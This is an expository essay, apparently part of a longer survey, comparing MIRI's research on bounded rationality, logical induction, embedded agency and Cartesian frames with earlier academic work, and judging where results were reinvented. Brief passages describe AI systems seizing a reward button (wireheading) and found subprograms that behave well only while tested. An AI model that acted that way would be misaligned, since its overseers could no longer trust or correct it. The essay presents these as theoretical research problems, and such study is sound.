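The looser standard makes it possible to build a program for an unknown deadline. The program runs the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2, 4 and 8 seconds. In the letter example, it does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the fast method for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and runs the slow method for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times faster, it has the fast method's answer after half a second and the slow method's after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine has its first answer after 2 seconds and its second, from the middle method, after 7, so the program on the faster machine is never behind, whatever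 the deadline.

Psychologists have applied the same standard to people. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, argues that people who seem irrational may only be failing a test that no real agent could pass. A decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it comes too late. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis. They ask what the best use of a limited mind would be, and compare the answer with what people do. For example, people who estimate a number often stay too close to the first figure they hear. Lieder and Griffiths explain that people stop adjusting their estimate when the added accuracy would no longer be worth the effort. However, a researcher who can freely choose how much effort to assume thinking takes could make almost any behaviour look rational.

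### What MIRI wanted instead

The forum writers' stated aim is hard to distinguish from Good's or Russell's. LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality* describes a rational approach for an agent "given its limited resources and knowledge". In 2015, MIRI asked for something narrower, a theory of how to reason about a program whose code you know but whose output you don't. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask for an account of rational belief for agents smaller than the world they live in. They want its foundations to be as strong as those that standard probability theory gives an agent that can consider every possible world. They call the related problem of including a model of yourself in your model of the world "naturalized induction".

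MIRI's researchers knew some of the earlier work. Their main paper on logical uncertainty, from 2016, cites Simon, two works by Russell and Wefald, and a recent review by Russell of his ideas about rationality, but not the 1995 paper.

Demski and Garrabrant object to definitions that choose an agent from outside the world. They criticize Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 definition of intelligence, which imagines an extremely capable designer picking an agent to place in the world. An agent already in the world can't step outside it to compare all the programs it might have been, so it has to decide what to think about next using the program it has. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) connect this objection to Russell's definition, which also moves the decision from the agent to its designer. They add that the designer may face the same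 problems of self-reference as the agent.

The objection is right that the formula identifies the best program without describing how that program reasons. But Russell and Subramanian left this open on purpose, to allow for systems that act well without any explicit reasoning. They also pointed out that designers control programs, and they expected the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane". They wanted to define a desirable property that engineers could prove a system has.

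Besides giving a definition, they showed how to construct the best sequence of methods, and how a designer could learn the methods from examples and limit how far the result fell short of the best. Metareasoning, the other part of Russell's work, directly addresses how a program should choose its next computation. It would therefore be unfair to say that this research ignores how a limited agent reasons.

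The objection is stronger for an agent that must do the designer's job itself. In the 1995 paper, the learning algorithm is outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian called extending the work to agents that learn one of the most interesting open questions, and expected that such an agent might have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". This is close to MIRI's problem of an agent that builds its own successor. The environment in the 1995 definition also responds only to what the agent does, so it can't include a predictor that reads the agent's code.

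Choosing programs instead of acts also had a precedent in decision theory. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Players with unlimited reasoning always defect. But if each player is a simple machine with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. UDT moves from acts to policies for a different reason, which is that other agents may predict the policy.

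Forum writers are still working through the consequences of limited resources. In standard planning, the Bellman equation lets an agent find the best plan by choosing the best action in each state separately. This method fails when a program has too little memory to treat every state differently, because a rule that helps in one state may hurt in another. A June 2025 LessWrong post is titled *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*. Russell and Subramanian had already avoided this problem by optimising the whole program at once.

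### Probabilities for mathematics

Much of MIRI's work on limited reasoning concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already determines to be true or false. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. In probability theory, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

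Good pointed out this problem in 1950. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated it with remote digits of π and asked for a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking. The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once the person knows about it. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that discovering an implication could count as new evidence. This would explain how Einstein's theory of gravity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what consistent probabilities for logical sentences look like, and in 2004 he proposed a way for reasoners with limited powers of deduction to assign probabilities in arithmetic.

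These proposals mostly cover how a reasoner should treat implications it has found, and give less guidance on what probability to assign a statement before anyone has proved it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

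Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that must compute its trades in time polynomial in the day's number. On any day, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of true and false that the proofs so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market.

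Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day *t*, the trader has risked at most $0.50 × *t*, and after that every share earns a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader's total profit grows without limit, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, though neither has a proof. A trader who buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10.

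This condition has many consequences. Prices must converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If a quick program can generate a list of theorems, then for large *n* the market gives the *n*th theorem a high price by day *n*, even if its proof arrives much later. If nobody can predict the digits of π quickly, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their system to have two of them, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it, and proved that ten others follow.

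### A forecaster's paradox

The hard part is showing that such prices exist. One obstacle is a statement like "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. No price satisfies traders who switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who buys at a low price and sells at a high one must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. The system combines the traders into one large trader, adding more traders each day, and finds prices at which the large trader has almost nothing to gain. The price of the paradoxical statement then approaches 50 cents.

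Statisticians had met the same paradox in the 1980s. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast is 30 per cent, and likewise for other numbers. Philip Dawid pointed out in 1985 that any fixed forecasting method will be badly calibrated if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who adds some randomness to the forecasts can be well calibrated however the weather turns out.

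Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had meanwhile rebuilt much of probability theory around betting. In their 2001 book, a set of forecasts is bad if a gambler who never risks more than a fixed sum can become arbitrarily rich by betting against it. In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer proved that a forecaster can always choose a forecast at which the gambler makes no money, as long as the gambler's strategy changes continuously with the forecast. For example, if the gambler would bet on rain at low forecasts and against it at high ones, there is a forecast in between at which the gambler doesn't bet.

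The main step in constructing a logical inductor uses the same idea. *Logical Induction* has a long bibliography and credits many predecessors. It describes Hacking's approach as similar in spirit, takes its definition of consistency from Gaifman's 1964 paper, and presents its results as extending a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues on learning from prediction markets. But it cites none of the work on calibration and betting by Dawid, Foster and Vohra, or Shafer and Vovk, and it omits Gaifman's 2004 paper. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge and adds a comparison with epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief.

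A logical inductor still differs from the earlier forecasters in that it can work without prompt feedback. In the usual forecasting problem, the forecaster learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. A logical inductor may wait arbitrarily long for a proof, and some statements never get one. It also has to price all the statements of a formal language together, including statements about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's wealth by the possibilities that remain open, so a trader can profit from inconsistent prices before anyone knows which statements are true.

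*Logical Induction* acknowledges that its system is extremely slow and that no computer can calculate in general how long it will take to reach good probabilities. The system also cannot concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision, so it does no metareasoning. The paper cites work by Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues on that problem and leaves it open. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor a useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. Predicting what a particular machine can do would require both.

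### Learning which advice to trust

An agent that maximises expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities has trouble evaluating acts it doesn't take, because it never sees what would have happened if it had. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define a rational agent by how it learns from the rewards it actually gets.

Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

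- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested its advice and found it wanting. The running total of reward minus promise in those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose that in every round one option gives a reward of 0.6 and another gives a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the first option and promises 0.6. Because that option always delivers 0.6, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually stay at 0.6 or more. By the first condition, the agent's rewards must then average at least 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting on them yields only 0.5 on average, so it must choose the first option nearly every time.

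The conditions also give an answer where ordinary decision theory gives none. Suppose the first option pays ½, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it would take and see that the other was better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the ½, since the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

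The agent chooses its actions by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small regular allowances let them bid again eventually. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

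Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. They may also settle on other outcomes, so the theory does not guarantee cooperation.

A boundedly optimal program gets the best results possible on a particular machine, but such programs are hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues can construct their agent for a very wide range of problems, but they guarantee good behaviour only in the long run. They say there can be no theory of how best to use, for instance, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Russell and Subramanian did find the best use of the available seconds for the letter-sorting machine, where the designer knows the methods and the distribution of deadlines.

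### Which parts were already there

MIRI's general aim of describing the best that a limited reasoner can do dates back at least to Good's 1971 paper, and Russell and Subramanian had made it precise by 1995. But none of the MIRI results described here repeats a theorem about bounded optimality or the value of computation. The 2016 paper cited Simon and Russell, and the 2023 paper compared its approach with bounded optimality in detail. This half of the work takes a different approach to an old problem, and its references were incomplete at first but good later. It added a treatment of agents that learn in a world which may contain predictions of them. It is hard to show that ignoring the 1995 paper did much harm, though logical inductors have no way to direct their effort to where it is most useful because the work neglected metareasoning.

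The work on logical uncertainty contains a clearer case of reinvention. *Logical Induction* uses continuity to find a price at which a bettor has nothing to gain. This step had appeared in a paper on forecasting eleven years earlier, which *Logical Induction* does not cite. The match covers only that step, and I know of no earlier system that assigns probabilities to every statement of arithmetic, learns patterns ahead of the proofs and handles statements about its own probabilities.

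Knowing the forecasting literature would probably have saved some effort and made the paper easier for statisticians to recognise. It might also have suggested ways to measure how fast the prices improve, since Vovk obtained explicit error limits for forecasts of this kind. Those limits rely on learning each outcome promptly, so they would not carry over directly to statements that may not be proved for centuries.

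## Embedded agency and earlier models of agents inside their world

Russell and Subramanian gave their programs limited time and memory, but still treated the agent and its environment as two separate things. A real machine is part of its environment. It runs on hardware that can overheat, and people can read and edit its code. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than it and made of the same stuff.

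Demski and Garrabrant surveyed the problems of embedded agents in a paper they first released in 2018 and substantially revised in August 2020. The survey contains puzzles and very few results, so its originality depends on whether others had already posed those puzzles and how far they had got in solving them.

### An agent outside its world

The survey's main example of the older picture is AIXI, an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program *q* that could be producing what it sees, and gives each one a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. It then picks the action

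*a*ₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σ 2^(−*ℓ*).

Each "max" is over one of AIXI's later actions, and the sum after it is over the observations and rewards that might follow. The last sum is over the programs that would produce exactly that history. Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, a 10-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for pressing a left button and a 13-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for pressing a right button. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of 8/9 from the left button and 1/9 from the right, and presses the left.

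Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is part of the world, as Emmy is, because it considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI.

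### Four problems for Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas. The first is decision theory. Emmy can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. She looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If she finds one in which *x* is larger, she takes the $5. Otherwise, she takes the $10.

Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If *P* had a proof, Emmy would find it and take the $5. The first half of *P* would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Emmy's theory can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*, and Emmy takes the $5 if she has enough time to search.

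The second area is embedded world-models. Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Emmy is too small to store even one complete possible world, which would have to include her and her model. Her model can also change what it describes. If a construction crew reads her map of an unfinished road and always builds the road somewhere else, no map she draws will be right.

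Robust delegation is about creating a successor or helper that can be trusted. If programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like, AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want. Researchers call this wireheading.

The fourth area, subsystem alignment, concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. An agent that searches through many programs for a useful one may find a program with aims of its own, which behaves well only while someone is testing it. Suppose a good program prints 1 forever, and a bad one prints 1 for a long time and then 0. As program length increases, the longest possible wait before a 0 grows faster than any computable function, so no practical amount of testing can rule out every bad program.

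### When the world runs the agent

Orseau and Ring had objected to the same picture six years earlier in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They compared it to dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, and warned that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't realise that its memory could be altered. They began with bounded optimality and moved the agent into its environment in two steps.

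In the first step, the environment stores the agent's code and memory. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines the program it actually gets, which may differ from the proposal. Even at this step, no reward-seeking agent can do well in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

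In the second step, the environment also runs the program. Separate actions and observations then disappear, leaving only a series of states *π*₁, *π*₂, *π*₃ and so on, where *π*₁ is the program that the designers wrote and the rest are what the world makes of it. The best program is

*π*\* = argmax *V*(*π*₁), over all programs *π*₁ of at most *l* bits,

where the value of a history is

*V*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ₋₁) = Σ *ρ*(*π*ₜ | *π*₁…*π*ₜ₋₁) · [*γ*ₜ *u*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ) + *V*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ)].

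The sum is over every possible next state *π*ₜ, and *ρ* is the probability that the world produces that state. The utility function *u* scores the history so far, and *γ*ₜ is the weight of time *t*. The limit *l* applies only to the program the designers write. No time limit is needed, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and its utility is 1 for each step that the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose that one starting square keeps its heart with probability 0.9 at every step, and another, which avoids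 gliders better, with probability 0.95. Their hearts last 9 and 19 further steps on average, so the designers should choose the second. The agent may have to learn a lot about its surroundings to survive, even if nobody wrote survival into its code as a goal.

This model can represent all four of Emmy's problems. Its agent is smaller than the world, can rewrite itself, and can die or fall apart. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent changes the world merely by calculating, so a calculation of what its actions will do has to take account of itself. They avoid this difficulty by ranking programs by their results and leaving the best program to handle self-reference as well as it needs to. The formula defines success without explaining how Emmy should reason. Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about a designer who stands outside the world is therefore fair, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make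 a similar one in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Self-copying machines and robots without maps

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann studied machines made of the same material as their surroundings. In his best-known design, which Arthur Burks published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, the world is a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and the machine is a pattern in the grid. The machine has a builder, which constructs whatever a tape describes, and a copier. If the tape describes the builder and the copier, the machine can build another of each, copy the tape and attach the copy to the new machine. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine uses it once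 as instructions and once as text to copy.

A machine can therefore contain a full description of its own design. Demski and Garrabrant use a closely related trick, called quining, to let Emmy's proof search refer to her own code. Von Neumann also saw that a machine could build a machine more complicated than itself if its tape described that machine. This covers the mechanics of delegation but not trust. His machines had no goals or beliefs, so decision theory, world-models and conflicts between subsystems did not come up.

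Roboticists ran into the problem of world-models in practice. In the 1980s a typical robot built a detailed internal map, made a plan and then moved, by which time its surroundings might have changed. Rodney Brooks of MIT instead built robots with layered control systems. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can check its surroundings again needs to remember less about them.

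Philip Agre and David Chapman applied a similar idea in Pengi (1987), a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi tracks a few things by their role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", rather than keeping a list of every bee and block. The same rule therefore still works when a different bee starts the chase.

This work, known as situated robotics, showed that an agent much smaller than its world can act well without a complete model of it. But Pengi, like Alexei, is outside its game, and neither Pengi nor Brooks's robots reasoned about their own code. Brooks's overriding rules settled conflicts only between subsystems that a designer had built on purpose. The work did not involve predictors or successors. In 1991 the philosopher David Kirsh questioned whether methods that suit an insect would extend to tasks that need concepts and planning, which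 are the tasks that concern Demski and Garrabrant.

### What a glider can know

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, treated a glider in the Game of Life as the agent. A glider has five live cells and moves one square diagonally every four steps. Beer's *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) uses the glider to make sense of autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea that a living thing is a process that keeps producing itself. A glider fits this description quite well, since its pattern persists while the cells that make it up change.

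*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer 2014) sorts everything that could happen at the glider's edge into events that destroy it and events that it survives. The glider's reactions to the events it survives show what it can distinguish. For example, a single live cell three squares away dies at the next step without affecting the glider, so the glider cannot distinguish it from empty space. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer 2019) goes further for very small grids and works out every possible history of a glider interacting with its surroundings.

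Orseau and Ring needed someone to choose a pattern and call it a heart. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, instead derive the conditions for a glider's survival from the glider's own organisation. Beer's work gives exact answers to two questions about world-models: where the agent ends and what it can detect from inside. It contributes little to the other three problems, because a glider doesn't make choices or build successors to serve it.

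### Limits on knowing a world from inside

Two physicists proved general limits on what an observer can learn about a system that contains it. Thomas Breuer showed in 1995 that such an observer cannot distinguish all the system's present states. Suppose a world consists of three switches, and one of them is the observer's memory. The world has eight states and the memory has two, so each memory state is compatible with four world states. Breuer's result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the world is deterministic. The result is consistent with von Neumann's design, because a machine's plan can be much shorter than a full account of its current state.

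David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) covers prediction and memory as well as observation. It considers any device that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world it is in. No device can correctly answer "Will your answer be no?", because either answer would be wrong. Two devices that can be set up independently also cannot both be reliable about each other. If the first is asked whether the second will answer yes, and the second is asked whether the first will answer no, then the first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ. More computing power does not remove these limits, and the proof does not depend on the laws of physics.

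Breuer's theorem and Wolpert's argument are exact versions of two of Demski and Garrabrant's points about world-models. Breuer's theorem corresponds to their remark that an agent "can't fit inside its own head", and Wolpert's argument to their road crew example. Neither Breuer nor Wolpert tried to say what an observer should believe or do given these limits, and their theorems do not cover delegation or subsystem alignment.

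### What MIRI cited

MIRI knew Orseau and Ring's work well. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, described a 2011 result by Ring and Orseau that some advanced agents would take direct control of their own inputs, as wireheading rats do. The next year Fallenstein and Soares presented their work on self-reference as an extension of space-time embedded intelligence, using the phrase in their title, and published it in a conference volume that Orseau co-edited. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Soares asked how an agent could infer a universe that contains and computes it, and reviewed related problems that Ray Solomonoff and Hutter had formalised.

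*Embedded Agency* also reorganises an earlier MIRI agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in which Soares and Fallenstein listed realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in successors as separate topics. Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a "refactoring" of that one.

The survey's references include Hutter, Orseau and Ring, and the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, but not von Neumann, Brooks, Agre, Chapman, Beer, Breuer or Wolpert. On wireheading, the survey cites a 2014 book and a 2016 paper but not Ring and Orseau's 2011 result, which MIRI had discussed in its own interview. Researchers outside MIRI also left out earlier work. Orseau and Ring used gliders to threaten an agent in the Game of Life without citing Beer, whose first paper on gliders was then eight years old. *Ethical Artificial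 Intelligence* (2014), by contrast, has a chapter on embedded agents that credits Orseau and Ring throughout. It also reports their finding that agents whose choices nobody can predict can earn more reward than deterministic ones, which is directly relevant to Emmy's dealings with predictors.

### Embedded agents in recent academic work

Researchers in the AIXI tradition have since tried to put AIXI inside its world. The most obvious way is to have it predict its own actions and its observations as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. They prove that in a world that just repeats each action back to the agent, there are sequences of actions for which the agent never settles on predicting the repetition. An adversary would have to choose those actions, and the agent might never take them on its own, so it is still unknown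 whether the design fails in practice. A different way of normalising the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic environment that a computer could run.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. When any definite answer would be false, the oracle answers at random. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who could predict each other's exact moves would face a contradiction, but they can consistently predict that each will play every move a third of the time. Reflective AIXI can therefore treat other reflective AIXI agents as an ordinary part of the world, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

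*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach into a theory of several agents that learn about one another. Most of the researchers work at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so its own action is evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose an agent is one of the two prisoners from the section on functional decision theory, and gives a probability of 40 per cent to both staying silent, 40 per cent to both confessing, and 10 per cent to each of the mixed outcomes. Whichever it chooses, the chance that its partner has chosen the same then becomes 80 per cent. Silence is the better choice when that chance is above about 71 per cent, so the agent stays silent.

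Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents settle into a stable pattern in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs, as long as those beliefs initially gave some probability to the true universe. They also construct a predictor that meets this condition. They present the approach as an alternative to functional decision theory. In their account, the agent doesn't have to suppose anything logically impossible, because it is only uncertain which program it is running.

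However, this solves only part of Emmy's first problem. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never does so, and therefore never finds out that it was wrong. Demski and Garrabrant had described the same trap, in which an agent always turns left because it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

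Meulemans and colleagues credit Demski and Garrabrant with the shift to embedded agency and describe MIRI's reflective oracles as a "landmark mathematical construction". They leave open how an agent can safely change its own goals or decision rule, citing Orseau and Ring and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine on that question. Their ideal agents cannot run on any computer and must all consult the same predictor.

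Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, focus instead on the agent's size. They represent the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation such as the Game of Life, and cite both *Embedded Agency* and Orseau and Ring. They prove that if the machine's surroundings can affect it only through its inputs, it is equivalent to an ordinary agent that sees part of its environment and acts on it. Emmy can then have clear input and output channels after all, though she is still too small to model everything. In their theory, the agent's goal is to keep behaving in new ways that it can learn to predict, and an agent that stops learning does badly at this. In their tests, standard deep neural networks struggled to keep this up, while simpler linear networks did better the larger they were.

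### What was new in the survey

Orseau and Ring introduced the basic picture of an agent that its world stores, runs and can rewrite. MIRI had credited them since 2014, so this is not reinvention. Demski and Garrabrant's discussion of self-knowledge comes closer to reinvention, because Breuer and Wolpert had already published precise theorems about points that it makes informally and without citing either author. The work overlaps with situated robotics only in theme, since Brooks, Agre and Chapman wanted robots that worked, while Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of ideal reasoning.

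Demski and Garrabrant's main addition was to present decision theory, world-models, delegation and subsystem alignment as consequences of one fact, that agents are part of the world they reason about. None of the earlier work covers all four at the level of the agent's own reasoning. MIRI researchers made a more solid contribution three years before the survey with reflective oracles, which make some mutual prediction possible where Wolpert's argument rules out definite answers.

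The missing references probably did little damage. From Wolpert's theorems, readers could have learned which kinds of self-prediction are impossible for any machine and which are merely hard for AIXI. Beer's glider could have served as a worked example of an agent inside its world. The survey has no such example, since Emmy is only a character in a story. The robotics literature is less clearly a loss, because it offered ways to manage without a complete model but few general principles a theorist could have used.

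## Cartesian frames and Chu spaces

Describing what an embedded agent can do is hard without a boundary between the agent and everything else, but the world has no built-in boundary of this kind. In October 2020, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the survey on embedded agency, proposed treating any such boundary as one of many ways to divide the same world. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* was the first of twelve forum posts on the idea. A Cartesian frame lists the choices open to an agent, the possible states of its surroundings, and the world that results from each combination. The name alludes to Descartes's dualism.

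The introduction describes Cartesian frames as "exactly Chu spaces", which mathematicians have studied since the 1970s. Garrabrant gave them a new name to mark a new interpretation, in which they describe agents. Since he acknowledged borrowing the mathematics, the charge of reinvention depends on whether the interpretation was new.

### A driver finds a new road

A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of possible environments, and · is a function that gives a world *a* · *e* in *W* for every option *a* and environment *e*. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

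Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper for philosophers, give the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road has a good view in sunshine but is slow in rain. The driver then discovers a road through the countryside. The "worlds" in this example are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
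| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first two rows are her old frame, and all three are her new one. The table gives no probabilities for the weather, so she can't use it to choose a road. Garrabrant wanted a theory of what agents could do, and left the question of how they should choose for later.

A morphism is a way of fitting one frame into another. A morphism from (*A*, *E*, ·) to (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

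*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* in *A* and *f* in *F*.

So *g* translates the first agent's options into the second's, *h* translates environments in the opposite direction, and the resulting world must be the same either way. There is a morphism from the driver's old frame to her new one that sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because it would have to send the country road to an old road that is worth 6 in some weather, and neither old road is ever worth 6.

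A morphism therefore suggests that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) points out that this combines two kinds of strength. A student who has decided not to cheat on a test was stronger yesterday, when she could still copy a classmate's answers for a guaranteed A+. She would also be stronger if she knew how strict her teacher was, because she would have fewer environments to worry about. There are morphisms from her present frame to both of these stronger frames, but none between the stronger frames themselves.

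### Ensuring, controlling and observing

An event *S* is a set of worlds, such as all those in which it rains. In the slides for a talk, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), an agent can ensure *S* if

there is an *a* in *A* such that, for every *e* in *E*, *a* · *e* is in *S*.

It can prevent *S* if some option keeps the world outside *S* in every environment. It controls *S* if it can do both.

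Suppose an agent either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can also ensure "umbrella or sunshine" by carrying the umbrella. But it does not control that event, because it cannot prevent it. Even if the agent leaves the umbrella at home, the sun might shine.

An agent can observe *S* if, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it has an option *a* that acts like *a*₀ when *S* is true and like *a*₁ when *S* is false. That is, in every environment *e*,

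if *a* · *e* is in *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*, and otherwise *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*.

Under this definition, which does not mention senses or memory, an agent can observe something if it can make its choice depend on it. The agent with two options cannot observe rain, because it has no option "carry an umbrella only if it rains". If we add that option and "carry one only if it is sunny", the agent can observe rain.

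If a frame has at least one possible environment, its agent cannot both control and observe the same event. Suppose the agent controls *S*, so that option *a*₁ always makes *S* true and option *a*₀ always makes it false. If the agent could also observe *S*, it would have an option that acts like *a*₀ when *S* is true and like *a*₁ when *S* is false. In any environment, if this option led to a world in *S*, it would be the world *a*₀ produces, which is outside *S*. If it led to a world outside *S*, it would be the world *a*₁ produces, which is in *S*. Both cases are impossible. The contradiction does not arise in a frame with no environments, because there is no case to check.

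Some consequences are strange. A bystander with only one option can observe everything, since it trivially follows every rule, while an agent that fully determines the outcome can observe nothing. If we add an environment in which a meteor strikes before the umbrella carrier is born, the carrier no longer controls anything but can "observe" the meteor. Garrabrant grants that this may be counterintuitive, but answers that whatever an agent can condition its choices on is the closest thing to an input in this theory. The theorem also suggests an order in time, since what an agent observes should come before what it controls.

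### Chu spaces as games and as minds

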